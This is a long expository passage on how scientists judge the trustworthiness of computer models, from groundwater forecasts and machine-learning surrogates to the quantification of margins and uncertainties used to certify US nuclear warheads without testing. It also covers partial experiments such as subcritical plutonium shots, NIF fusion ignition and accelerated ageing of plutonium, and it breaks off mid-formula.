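Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the ordinary sense of establishing that it is true. They accept that the mathematics inside a program may be verifiable, because it forms a closed system in which every term has a fixed meaning. A groundwater model is an open system because it needs the permeability of rock across a whole region, which geologists have measured at only a few points and on a much smaller scale than the model uses. It also relies on assumptions that may not hold at a new site.

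A model can match observations and still be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues note that different models can produce the same output, and that two errors in one model can cancel each other unnoticed. They also criticise the common procedure of calibrating a model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. The model usually does badly on the test, so the modellers adjust its parameters again, which makes the second half of the data part of the calibration. They say that such a model has only "forced empirical adequacy".

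The usual reply is that a model need only be adequate for a stated purpose. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but engineers rely on it because its errors are negligible for their work. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, conclude that validity belongs to a particular prediction rather than to a model, since the same model can predict one quantity well and another badly. Researchers at Sandia had taken a similar position on models of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the purpose was to show compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this assumes that the regulations are adequate. Rykiel (1996) found the same argument among ecologists, some of whom thought validation essential and some impossible, while others held that a model can only be invalidated.

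The reply is logically sound, because a certifier does not need a true model, only one whose errors are small enough in the conditions that matter. But much then depends on the statement of purpose, which has to name the quantity, the conditions and the accuracy required. The reply also does not address the stronger part of the critique, which is the record of actual forecasts. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater predictions after the event. None of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases, modellers had calibrated on a few years of data that did not cover the natural range of conditions. In general, such forecasts failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it, such as a change in climate.

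Manufactured systems should be easier to model, because their builders choose the materials and can measure the parts. The dispute over warhead simulations is partly about how much of this advantage remains after decades of ageing.

### Predicting quantities that nobody has measured

Another limitation of the Kennedy–O'Hagan formula for certifiers is that it describes the discrepancy in the quantity engineers measured, which is often not the one they need to predict. For example, engineers who measure how far a structure bends do not directly learn how wrong the model is about the load that would break it.

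Oliver and colleagues propose a way around this for models that combine reliable theory with less reliable parts. In a model of a building, for example, the laws of motion are reliable, but the rule for how the material responds to strain is uncertain. They call such a rule an embedded model, and they attach the discrepancy to it instead of to the final output. An error in the rule then affects every quantity the model calculates, so engineers can use what they learn about the error from measured quantities when they predict unmeasured ones.

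This also explains how extrapolation can be legitimate. A building may be larger than any that engineers have tested, while the strain at each point in its beams stays within the range they have measured in the laboratory. The model as a whole extrapolates, but its unreliable part only interpolates. Oliver and colleagues require that an embedded model be used only within the range in which it has been calibrated and tested. After calibration and validation, they add a third step, predictive assessment, which checks whether this requirement is met and whether the prediction depends on anything that the tests did not exercise.

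They demonstrate the procedure on a simulated weight that bounces on a spring, with a fluid-filled damper to slow it down. The engineers have noisy records of the position of a weight of mass 1 and another of mass 2, and they want the maximum speed of a weight of mass 5. They assume that the damper has constant strength. In fact the fluid warms up as the weight moves, which changes the damping. Oliver and colleagues consider three levels of knowledge:

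- The engineers believe that the model is correct apart from its unknown parameters. After calibration on mass 1 the errors look small, but given the stated uncertainty, several of the observations are about one-in-a-million events. The engineers must reject the model, because without an explanation for the misfit they cannot tell how large it would be at mass 5.
- The engineers know that the damper is at fault but not why. They can widen the uncertainty until it covers the data, but they still have no reason to think that the same allowance will be enough for mass 5.
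- The engineers have noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so it should heat the fluid less and the damping should vary less. An allowance calibrated on mass 1 should therefore be more than enough for mass 5.

The engineers can test the third argument before relying on it. When Oliver and colleagues recalibrated the model on mass 2, the variation in damping needed to explain the data fell from 0.041 to 0.023, as the argument implied. The true maximum speed for mass 5 was then well within the predicted range.

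The second and third cases use the same equations and data, but extrapolation is justified only in the third, because there the engineers know why the model is wrong. The example is small and its inventors knew the answer, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how often real engineers would find the right explanation. Oliver and colleagues also admit that the procedure cannot detect "unknown unknowns". If an unrecognised effect influences the prediction but not the tests, every check will pass.

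### Scales of credibility

Several organisations have turned these checks into scoring systems. The predictive capability maturity model, which William Oberkampf and others developed at Sandia, rates a simulation from 0 to 3 on six elements, including verification, validation, the treatment of uncertainty and how faithfully the model represents the physics. Jakeman and colleagues follow it in treating trust in a model as a matter of degree. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, engineers had applied a debris model far outside its data. After the loss, NASA published a standard that rates eight factors from 0 to 4, including the quality of the input data and the model's history of use. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on simulations of medical devices starts from the decision instead. Manufacturers should provide more evidence when a decision depends more heavily on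 the model or when a wrong decision could do more harm.

These scales make it harder to overlook a missing check when a simulation is impressive. But they grade the work engineers have done on a model, and a high grade earned in one set of conditions does not apply to another. Even with perfect code, careful measurements and a close fit up to an effort of 4, the friction model's prediction at 20 would still be wrong by 74%.

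### Models learned from data

A detailed simulation can take days to run, so engineers increasingly train machine-learning models to imitate it in a fraction of the time. Jakeman and colleagues stress that a conventional simulation starts from laws such as the conservation of energy, which also hold outside the tested range, whereas a learned model infers patterns from examples. Unless its designers build such laws in, the learned model has no reliable theory to support extrapolation.

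Neural operators are networks that engineers train to solve physical equations. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) warns that they may fail catastrophically on unfamiliar inputs even when they score very well on familiar ones. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) reports a test on flexible robot arms bent by cables. The researchers trained several networks on 80,000 examples and then tried them on arms whose dimensions lay outside the training range. Accuracy improved slightly just outside the range, but errors grew farther out. The network that was most accurate inside the range had errors that grew exponentially outside it until it was the least accurate, so an engineer who chose by accuracy inside the range would have picked the worst network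 for extrapolation.

The robot researchers suggest adding physics to the training, which may help. But *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026) reports that such methods have so far mainly targeted interpolation.

Weather forecasting provides the largest body of evidence, and it is more favourable to learned models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI forecasts underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the underestimates grew with the margin by which the record was broken. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) replies that this may not be a failure to extrapolate, because the models each produced a single forecast and were trained to predict the average of all plausible outcomes. That average is nearly always less extreme than the most extreme outcomes, so even a perfect forecast of it will look too moderate if an evaluator selects only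 the days on which a record fell.

A fairer test uses models that produce many possible forecasts, and measures how much probability they gave to a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such AI systems with the leading physics-based one, run by the European weather centre, on temperature and wind over land in 2022. They defined records from the years 1979 to 2021. The AI systems did better on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage grew as heat records became more extreme, but shrank as wind records did. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every one of the physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI systems they tested.

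But the papers disagree about the physics-based system. Wessel and colleagues find that it predicts heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues find that it predicts the most extreme ones too often. The two papers checked forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather, which may explain part of the conflict. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that, for single forecasts, changing only the reconstruction can reverse the ranking of models.

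These results refute the general claim that learned models fail as soon as conditions pass the historical record, but they do not show that such models can extrapolate without limit. The AI systems trained on weather from the whole world, and a temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary in another. Like the large building whose beams stay within the tested strain, a local record may be outside the town's past data but within the range of the training data. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right, and can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. Someone who uses a learned model to certify a system for a rare emergency may have no such comparison until the emergency comes.

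## Margins and uncertainties in nuclear warheads

A simulation can predict how much energy a warhead's primary will release, with a range of uncertainty. Whether that range is acceptable depends on how far the prediction is above the minimum the secondary needs. The US weapons laboratories make this comparison for the stages of the explosion that could fail, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

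### Why error propagation breaks down near a threshold

Engineers usually calculate the uncertainty in a result by error propagation. Suppose that a result R depends on several inputs, x₁ to xₙ. The engineer multiplies the uncertainty in each input by the rate at which R changes with it:

δRᵢ = (∂R/∂xᵢ) × δxᵢ

If the input errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of these terms. A more cautious method is to add their sizes. For example, if the load on a steel beam is uncertain by 3% and the stiffness of the steel by 4%, the sag is uncertain by 5% by the first method and 7% by the second.

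This works because a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. Eardley and colleagues, who reviewed QMU for JASON in 2005, use their petrol engine to explain where it fails. Let x be the energy of the spark and R(x) the energy that the burning fuel releases. Suppose the fuel needs a spark of at least 10 units to ignite, and the ignition system delivers 12, give or take 3. A spark slightly stronger than 12 releases hardly any more energy, so the curve is nearly flat there and error propagation gives almost no uncertainty in the output. But a spark of 9, which is within the stated range, does not ignite the fuel, and the slope at 12 cannot be used to predict the drop at 10.

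Eardley and colleagues therefore measure a distance instead of a slope. They first specify Rₘᵢₙ, the smallest output that the user will accept. The threshold xₜₕ is the spark energy at which R(xₜₕ) = Rₘᵢₙ. Around it lies the cliff, where the output may also become very sensitive to other conditions, such as the fuel mixture. They call the whole ignition step a gate, because almost the only thing that matters afterwards is whether the spark passed the threshold. If x₀ is the spark energy that the designer intends and U is the uncertainty about it, the margin is

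M = x₀ − U − xₜₕ

and the engine needs M to be positive. Here M = 12 − 3 − 10 = −1, so the design fails.

Other engineers leave U out of the margin, write M = x₀ − xₜₕ, and require M to be larger than U. The margin is then 2, which is not larger than U, so the design fails. The two conventions always agree on whether a design passes, but M/U is higher by 1 under the second. If the makers raised the intended spark to 19, which is 3U above the threshold, M/U would be 2 under the first convention and 3 under the second.

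### What a ratio implies about failure

Nobody can turn such a ratio into a probability of failure without knowing what U stands for and how the errors are distributed. In the design with a spark of 19, the engine cannot misfire if U is an absolute limit on the error, because the spark never falls below 16. If U is the standard deviation of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the spark falls below the threshold about 0.13% of the time.

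A Lorentzian distribution also has a single central peak, but large errors are far more common. Its width is usually given as the half-width, the distance from the centre at which the curve falls to half its height. If U is the half-width, the probability of failure is

½ − (1/π) × arctan 3 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. The table repeats the calculation for other distances.

| Nominal value above threshold | M/U with M = x₀ − U − xₜₕ | M/U with M = x₀ − xₜₕ | Failure probability, Gaussian | Failure probability, Lorentzian |
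|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2U | 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 3U | 2 | 3 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 6U | 5 | 6 | 1 in a billion | 5% |
| 11U | 10 | 11 | Below 10⁻²⁷ | 3% |

Moving the design from 3U to 6U above the threshold makes a Gaussian failure more than a million times less likely, but only halves the probability of a Lorentzian one. Reducing the Lorentzian probability to 0.13% would take a margin of about 236U. This comparison is a little unfair, because a half-width is not the same measure as a standard deviation, but even if the two curves are scaled so that the middle half of the errors covers the same range, the Lorentzian failure probability at three Gaussian standard deviations is about 7%. Whether a given ratio of margin to uncertainty is reassuring therefore depends on the tails of the distribution, where engineers have the fewest measurements.

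Eardley and colleagues describe a long tail, in everyday terms, as the chance that something is "broken". Aircraft engineers have made that chance very small in critical systems through cautious design, long experience and duplicate parts. Warhead designers have too little data to measure the distributions for nuclear components, so they estimate them from simulations and expert judgement. Eardley and colleagues consider the Gaussian figure better than a weapon needs but probably not good enough for an engine. At that figure, a cylinder in an ordinary car engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute would misfire about twice in the 1,500 times it fires each minute.

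In *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a guide for newcomers at the Livermore laboratory, Raboin (2013) assumes Gaussian curves for convenience and warns that efforts to predict the tails accurately can be misplaced. Raboin's priority is to establish a large margin, then to estimate the uncertainty cautiously. On Raboin's scale, which uses the second convention and one standard deviation, a ratio above 3 indicates high confidence, and a ratio below 2 calls for more detailed study.

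This advice is sensible, but small errors in U can still matter. In one of Raboin's examples, the threshold averages 3 and the performance averages 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined uncertainty is √2, or 1.41, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 5/1.41 = 3.54. If the two standard deviations are really 10% and 20% larger, the ratio falls by only 13%, to 3.07, but the failure probability, assuming Gaussian distributions, rises about fivefold, from 0.02% to 0.11%.

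It also matters whether the uncertainty comes from differences between weapons or from ignorance about something they all share. The National Academies illustrate this with two imaginary stockpiles. In one, loose manufacturing means that 10% of the weapons will fail. In the other, the weapons are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that some property of their materials will make every one of them fail. The chance that at least one of two weapons works is 99% in the first stockpile and 90% in the second.

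For this reason, engineers may read the same ratio differently. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) explains the view from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Under the second convention, a ratio of 1 means 84% reliability if U is the standard deviation of Gaussian variation between components. But if U represents only ignorance, and the analysts have bounded it correctly, any ratio above 1 means the weapon will work. The uncertainty about the nuclear parts is mostly ignorance. Raboin reports that there are too few test data to measure their reliability, so the figure given to the Defense Department is asserted to be 1.0.

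### From the engine to the warhead

The laboratories began using QMU around 2000 to judge changes to the W87 missile warhead. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006), written in 2003, was the first joint description of the method. Goodwin and Juzaitis were then senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts of warheads.

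In Goodwin and Juzaitis's method, a group of experts divides the explosion into stages and draws up a watch list of credible ways the weapon could fail. For each item, the experts choose a physical quantity and set limits it must stay within. The laboratory then estimates how far the weapon operates from the nearest limit and adds up the uncertainties. This gives a "confidence ratio", M/U under the second convention, which must be well above 1 for every item. The laboratory attends to items with low ratios first. Los Alamos had already used this reasoning to decide whether an expensive experiment was worthwhile, by estimating how much it would reduce the uncertainty at a particular gate.

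In practice the threshold is uncertain as well. The National Research Council's *Overview* of QMU, part of the National Academies' 2009 review, gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, a threshold that varies by up to 5 volts between detonators. Engineers supply it with 150 volts, which may vary by up to 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15, a ratio of 3.3. Even the lowest supply voltage, 140 volts, exceeds the highest threshold, 105 volts, by 35 volts.

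Under the JASON group's first convention, the margin is those 35 volts and the ratio is 2.3. If the 5 and 10 volts were standard deviations and engineers combined them by Raboin's rule, the uncertainty would be 11.2 volts and the ratio 4.5. Someone given only the ratio cannot tell which calculation produced it.

Engineers can find the voltage a detonator needs by firing many of them, but they cannot explode a series of weapons with weaker and weaker primaries to find the lowest yield that still drives the secondary. That yield is the most important gate in a typical warhead. According to the National Research Council, the laboratories rarely conducted underground tests at such thresholds even before the moratorium. They now estimate the thresholds mainly with simulations. The National Academies explain that these simulations use four adjustable parameters, called "knobs", to represent physics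 that nobody understands in detail, and that designers calibrate the knobs against past explosions and other experiments.

The margin may therefore depend on how well a calibrated model extrapolates towards a cliff, where few observations are available to check it. Eardley and colleagues warn that simulations begin to break down in this region, and that statistical analysis of their output may then add little. However, laboratory staff told them that when a simulation starts to behave chaotically as its parameters change, it is a very good sign that a cliff is near.

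### What outside reviewers found

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the failure modes that the laboratories had studied, the margin was 2 to 10 times the uncertainty. The people applying the method disagreed about what it was, including whether statistics was its foundation. Some senior designers feared that younger colleagues would rely on simulations instead of learning from the records of nuclear tests, and some of the younger ones expected an endless search for precise answers to badly posed questions. Eardley and colleagues asked the two design laboratories to write an authoritative definition of QMU.

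The problem remained a year later, when GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) reported that Goodwin and Juzaitis had required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" without defining the word. Livermore would report a single ratio for an important failure mode, though its officials admitted that their way of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to give a single ratio for a gate, partly because the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. Officials at the design laboratories thought Sandia did not need QMU because it could test its components hundreds of times. Sandia's officials replied that they could not afford enough tests of every component, could not test any of them in a nuclear explosion, and had been using their own version of QMU for years.

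GAO also found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, had declared the development of QMU 10% complete in 2004 but could not document how it measured progress. NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively and that GAO had exaggerated the differences between them. It argued that two laboratories with different approaches can check each other, and that agreement between them increases confidence.

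The laboratories have good reason to use different methods, but not to give the same term different meanings. A table in the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* shows that in the 2007 assessment Los Alamos set the uncertainty, U, at two standard deviations and Livermore set it at one. A weapon with a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 4 at Livermore would therefore have a ratio of 2 at Los Alamos on the same evidence. To define the minimum primary yield, Los Alamos used a total yield above 80% as its criterion, and Livermore used one above 90%. The Council welcomed competition between methods but asked for common definitions, and noted that a joint group was already working on them.

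The reviewers also asked whether the ratios for individual gates could be combined into one probability that the weapon works. GAO reported that a council of scientific advisers to NNSA had seen no evidence that this was possible even in principle. Officials at the design laboratories answered that they did not try to combine the ratios and only made sure that the margin exceeded the uncertainty at each gate.

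This avoids a calculation that the data cannot support, but leaves the total risk unknown. If a weapon had 20 independent gates, each with a 0.13% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failing would be nearly 3%. The gates may not be independent either, since a stage that barely succeeds can leave less margin for the next. Eardley and colleagues suggest following the whole sequence in some cases, but they concede that this undermines the idea of a gate, which assumes that only passing or failing matters.

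A more serious problem is that a failure mode missing from the watch list has no ratio. Goodwin and Juzaitis call unknown problems the most daunting issue, and propose peer review and "red teams", separate groups with the power to question everything and do their own analysis. Raboin considers an unrecognised failure mode more serious than a poor estimate of a known one. In 2009 the National Academies found that the list of gates was still incomplete. A Sandia representative described that laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized". The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that in the 2007 assessment the laboratories had explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important.

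Eardley and colleagues accept that the procedure could miss a failure mode, but they don't consider this decisive, because the same argument could be used to reject every approach short of renewed testing. They believe that by 2005 designers understood nearly everything about how nuclear weapons work, at least qualitatively. They see a greater danger in experienced designers retiring without passing on what they knew.

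Eardley and colleagues also propose checking the experts' reliability by counting how many nuclear tests had unexpected results. From informal conversations, they estimate about 24 out of nearly 1,200, or 2%. This probably overstates the risk for weapons in the stockpile, which designers have tested and analysed more carefully than earlier ones. But it is about 15 times the 0.13% in the Gaussian example, so the chance of an expert mistake could easily matter more than the calculated chance of failure. They suggest that an independent historian make an exact count, which would make this comparison much more useful.

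Despite these problems, none of the reviewers wanted to abandon QMU. The National Academies judged it "sound and valuable" in 2009 because it organises simulations, experiments, old test data and expert judgement around specific ways a weapon might fail. They also said that it cannot certify a warhead by itself, as Eardley and colleagues had already concluded. Eardley and colleagues thought the Energy Secretary and the President need confidence from the laboratories, which is not the same as a ratio or a statistical summary.

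### Raising the margin

According to the National Academies, the laboratories want the ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, to be well above 1 because U is meant to cover the whole range of possible error but may miss part of the tails. When the ratio is too low, they can study the problem to reduce U or change the weapon to increase M.

A larger margin gives some protection even against errors that nobody has estimated correctly. It gives much less if the distribution has a very long tail, as the Lorentzian column shows, and none against a failure that does not depend on the quantity the designers improved. Raboin reports that the ratios for older weapons have risen mostly because the laboratories learned more about the uncertainties. In refurbished weapons, they have risen because designers deliberately increased the margins.

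The designers of the W88, a submarine missile warhead, wanted a high yield for its weight, which left the primary with a small margin even in the best conditions. The National Research Council reports that after Los Alamos applied quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to the warhead, the laboratory made two design changes that it expected to increase the margin. Eardley and colleagues describe a similar case in an unnamed weapon, where one component had an unsatisfactory ratio of margin to uncertainty. A design change would raise that ratio to a high value but reduce another part's ratio by a small, acceptable amount.

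But a change also takes the weapon further from the design that was tested, which may increase the uncertainty. The National Research Council warns that a change made to increase the yield margin could also create a safety problem if the explosive were set off accidentally at a single point. A laboratory that looked only at the yield ratio would count such a change as an improvement. For this reason, Eardley and colleagues insist that margins and uncertainties be studied together.

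The National Academies find the ratio M/U most useful for tracking changes over time. For example, designers can plot M/U against the age of the gas in a warhead's gas bottle to decide when to replace the bottle. If they calculate M/U the same way each time, they can see it decline even if they do not know the exact probability of failure. Raboin's rule is to assess each weapon in the worst conditions it may meet, which are often "old and cold".

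### The method in 2026

Scientists now also use margins and uncertainties to assess how long plutonium pits will last, the most important ageing question in the stockpile. In its 2026 study of plutonium, JASON defines a pit's lifetime as the age at which changes in the metal cause an unacceptable loss of margin. Lifetimes therefore differ between weapons, because a design with a larger margin can tolerate more ageing. JASON expects the laboratories to deliver updated margins and uncertainties as a function of pit age for every weapon system by fiscal year 2030, based partly on experiments with artificially aged plutonium.

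JASON still warns that some statistical analyses are difficult and risky, especially those that use historical measurements not designed to isolate the effect in question. It wants such analyses to be thoroughly documented and rigorously reviewed by outsiders before they influence major decisions. In 2005, Eardley and colleagues judged the record of nuclear tests too small and too uneven for statistics to be central to QMU.

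The method will also have to support weapons with fewer original parts. Congress requested the 2009 review partly to learn whether QMU could help certify a proposed new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, without a nuclear test. That programme did not go ahead, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) plans to complete the first W87-1 in fiscal year 2033 and describes it as the first modern warhead to be entirely newly manufactured. Eardley and colleagues had already written that if the United States began to rebuild its weapons instead of extending their lives, it would need a QMU analysis to have confidence in any weapon that was not an exact copy of a tested one.

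## Partial experiments and accelerated ageing

The weapons laboratories cannot explode a warhead to measure its margins, so they rely on experiments that reproduce part of the explosion. An experiment may replace plutonium with another metal, stop short of a chain reaction, or ignite fusion fuel with a laser. Each leaves out some of the physics, which the laboratories have to calculate instead.

### Breaking a wing

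Aircraft makers have an easier task, because they can test a finished wing to destruction. American and European rules require a wing to carry 150% of its limit load, the greatest load expected in service, for at least three seconds without failing. In a typical test, engineers hold an airframe in a steel rig and bend its wings upwards with hydraulic jacks. In 1995 Boeing broke the wings of a 777 at 154% of limit load. An Airbus A380 wing broke slightly below 150% in 2006. Airbus reinforced the design and justified the stronger wing with a computer model that it had recalibrated using the test measurements.

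This kind of test measures the margin directly, but only for a new wing under a slowly rising load. Schneider compares stewardship without explosions to putting new aircraft into service without flight tests. Miller replies that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. That is a fair defence of calculation, but makers still test because an experienced company's prediction can be slightly too optimistic, as it was for the A380 wing.

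One full-scale test can also support predictions about many conditions. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia used rockets to drive a prototype weapons transporter, loaded with mock warheads, into a barrier. The engineers will use the data to simulate many other crashes.

### Implosion with a substitute metal

In a hydrodynamic test, engineers build a close copy of a warhead's primary, replace the plutonium with a heavy metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction, such as depleted uranium, and set off the explosive. The test is called hydrodynamic because solid metal flows almost like a liquid under the pressure of the explosion. Goodwin's *Life-Extension Programs Encompass All Our Expertise* describes fibre-optic instruments that measure the metal's speed and a Los Alamos facility where two large X-ray machines produce three-dimensional images of the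 implosion.

These tests show whether the explosive drives the metal inwards evenly and on time. They leave out fission and plutonium, which has an unusual number of crystal forms and responds to pressure differently from the substitute metal. The laboratories study plutonium separately, for example by firing a gas gun at small samples in Nevada. Neither kind of experiment shows how plutonium behaves in the shape of a weapon.

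Some tests use smaller models. Miller writes that scaled experiments can reveal certain effects of ageing because the relevant equations are scalable. For an ideal fluid, halving every length and every time leaves the equations unchanged, so speeds, pressures and densities match at corresponding points. A half-size model implodes in the same way in half the time. This scaling fails when a length or time is fixed, such as the size of the grains in a metal or the distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission. A small model can therefore be good evidence about how the metal moves, but not about yield.

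### Plutonium without a chain reaction

Subcritical experiments use real plutonium. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025) describes how scientists compress it with explosives in a steel vessel, about 300 metres below the Nevada desert, without forming a critical mass. A pair of X-ray sources called Cygnus, installed in 2003, records how the metal moves, how its density changes and how symmetrical the implosion is. The Cipher Brief's *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?* reports that the United States carried out 33 such experiments between 1997 and 2023, little more than one a year.

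R&D World reports that in one Livermore series, the X-ray images closely matched the simulations. This is encouraging, but the series was designed to study safety, not performance. The Cipher Brief cites a budget document in which NNSA admitted that its instruments mostly limit such studies to the early part of the implosion. The plutonium is densest near the end, when a real weapon's chain reaction would grow rapidly. Los Alamos and Livermore identified this gap in 2014, more than two decades after the last US nuclear test.

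Two new machines should narrow the gap between subcritical experiments and full tests. Scorpius, an accelerator about 120 metres long, will take four X-ray images late in the implosion, but Gibson reports that it will not be ready until the early 2030s. ZEUS will send a burst of neutrons through the plutonium as it implodes. Some of these will cause fissions, which release gamma rays that a detector can count. In subcritical metal, each generation of neutrons is k times the size of the last, where k is less than 1. If k stays constant, one starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, or 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The gamma rays can therefore show how close the metal comes to a self-sustaining reaction. The Cipher Brief reports that ZEUS lost about two years because its designers changed the instrument and nobody noticed that it would no longer fit its tunnel.

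Even with these machines, the experiments will not reproduce boosting, the full yield of the primary or the ignition of the secondary. Miller thinks a slightly larger experiment would not help much. During an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, the United States tried "hydronuclear" tests, which briefly cross the threshold for a chain reaction, with nuclear yields equivalent to no more than 0.4 pounds (180 grams) of high explosive. Miller argues that a nuclear test becomes less valuable as its yield falls, and that subcritical experiments with good instruments are significantly more important.

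### Ignition by laser

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore studies the fusion that implosion experiments leave out. It aims 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The beams create X-rays that implode a tiny capsule inside, compressing and heating its heavy hydrogen until the nuclei fuse. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. This was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser put into the target.

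According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the lab's modellers had given the shot a 50.2% chance of passing that point, compared with 17.3% for the previous record design, from August 2021. They had used repeat shots of the older design to estimate how much flaws such as an uneven implosion reduce the yield. They then applied the same range of flaws to simulations of the new design, which had a thicker capsule wall and more laser energy. They predicted a yield two to three times the 2021 record of 1.35 megajoules, and the actual yield was 2.3 times that record.

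A single shot can hardly disprove a forecast of a 50% chance, so the predicted yield was the harder test. Kelli Humbird, one of the modellers, said afterwards that one good prediction does not validate a model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) reports that a shot in July 2023 used the same laser energy and released 3.88 megajoules, while two in October released 2.4 and 3.4. By October 2025 the facility had achieved ignition ten times, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*.

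Small changes to the capsule still have a large effect on yield. Its carbon shell contains a thin layer with added tungsten, and simulations suggested that the layer's sharp edges caused shell material to mix with the fuel. Livermore tried a layer in which the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the yield was up to 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot. One shot with the new capsule released 8.6 megajoules.

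Miller considers ignition a vindication of stockpile stewardship as a whole, since both depend on the same advances in simulation, instruments and materials. Success was also uncertain. By Miller's account, a National Academies committee wrote in 1997 that ignition appeared likely but privately put the odds at 50/50. In its report, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), the committee judged that predicting these experiments and achieving ignition were in many respects harder than making a nuclear weapon work. It added that significant surprises at NIF might be an objective sign of inadequacies in stewardship.

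By that standard, the record is mixed. Simulations of the first targets had predicted ignition, but yields began at a few kilojoules in 2011, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Celebrating the Milestone of Ignition*, and the programme missed its goal of igniting by 2012. Spaulding (2022), in *What Does a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Mean for Energy Production*, describes a decade of frustratingly slow progress, during which tiny imperfections spoiled the implosions and scientists adjusted their models. They found the errors by firing repeatedly, which they cannot do with a warhead. Ignition is therefore good evidence that the laboratories can correct a model when experiments contradict it, but weaker evidence that they would recognise a wrong model without such experiments. Their warhead models do, however, draw on data from past nuclear tests.

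Ignition also does not measure any warhead's margin. The 3.15 megajoules released in 2022 equal the energy of about 0.75 kilograms of TNT, and a 300-kiloton warhead releases some 400 million times as much. A laser, rather than a plutonium primary, drives the capsule, which contains no decades-old parts. The capsule also operates close to failure. A physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that any loss of energy can easily prevent ignition, whereas weapon designers try to stay far from such a threshold. The National Research Council accepted that NIF would leave many real engineering issues untested, but thought that a skilled scientist could develop judgement there and apply it to the stockpile.

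NIF also provides more direct evidence about particular materials. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says designers use NIF data to assess replacements for aged materials in the W80 warhead.

### The missing energy

NIF also helped settle the energy balance problem. In the 1960s Livermore developed its first two-dimensional simulations of nuclear explosions. When designers compared them with real tests, the explosions seemed to violate conservation of energy. Miller recounts that the problem became important when testing ended, because designers could no longer check their programs against new test data.

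Goodwin (2012) dates the theoretical breakthrough to 2011 and reports that 35 experiments at NIF validated the explanation and the simulations based on it. The laboratories have not published the mechanism, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the explanation is. Agreement with old tests would be weak evidence by itself, because those tests revealed the problem. The NIF experiments are stronger evidence because they supplied new data, though only under conditions a laser can create.

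The puzzle also shows that designers can produce a successful explosion without understanding it. Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos engineer who began work during the testing era, told Gibson that nuclear testing was "the world's biggest shortcut" because it let designers see whether a weapon worked without understanding every detail.

### Making plutonium age faster

Predicting how a warhead will age means extrapolating in time. *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, a response to JASON's 2026 study by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, gives the average age of a pit as about 43 years. Many pits must last for decades more. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. When an atom decays, it emits an alpha particle, which becomes helium trapped in the metal. The remaining uranium nucleus recoils and knocks other atoms out of place. Many of them move back, a process called annealing.

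To speed up radiation damage, researchers make plutonium that contains 7.5% plutonium-238, which has a half-life of about 88 years. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that this "spiked" metal accumulates damage 16 times faster, so four years in the laboratory correspond to 64 years in a weapon. By 2012, Livermore's oldest spiked samples had reached an equivalent age of about 150 years. Researchers could compare them with equally damaged ordinary plutonium only up to an equivalent age of 50 years, the age of the oldest ordinary samples at the time.

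Spiking does not speed up every process equally. If damage arrives 16 times faster at the same temperature, annealing has only a sixteenth of the time to repair each unit of it. A spiked sample may then look worse than a real pit of the same nominal age. Warming the sample speeds up annealing, but by different amounts for different processes. The rate of a process driven by heat usually follows

rate = A × exp(−E/RT)

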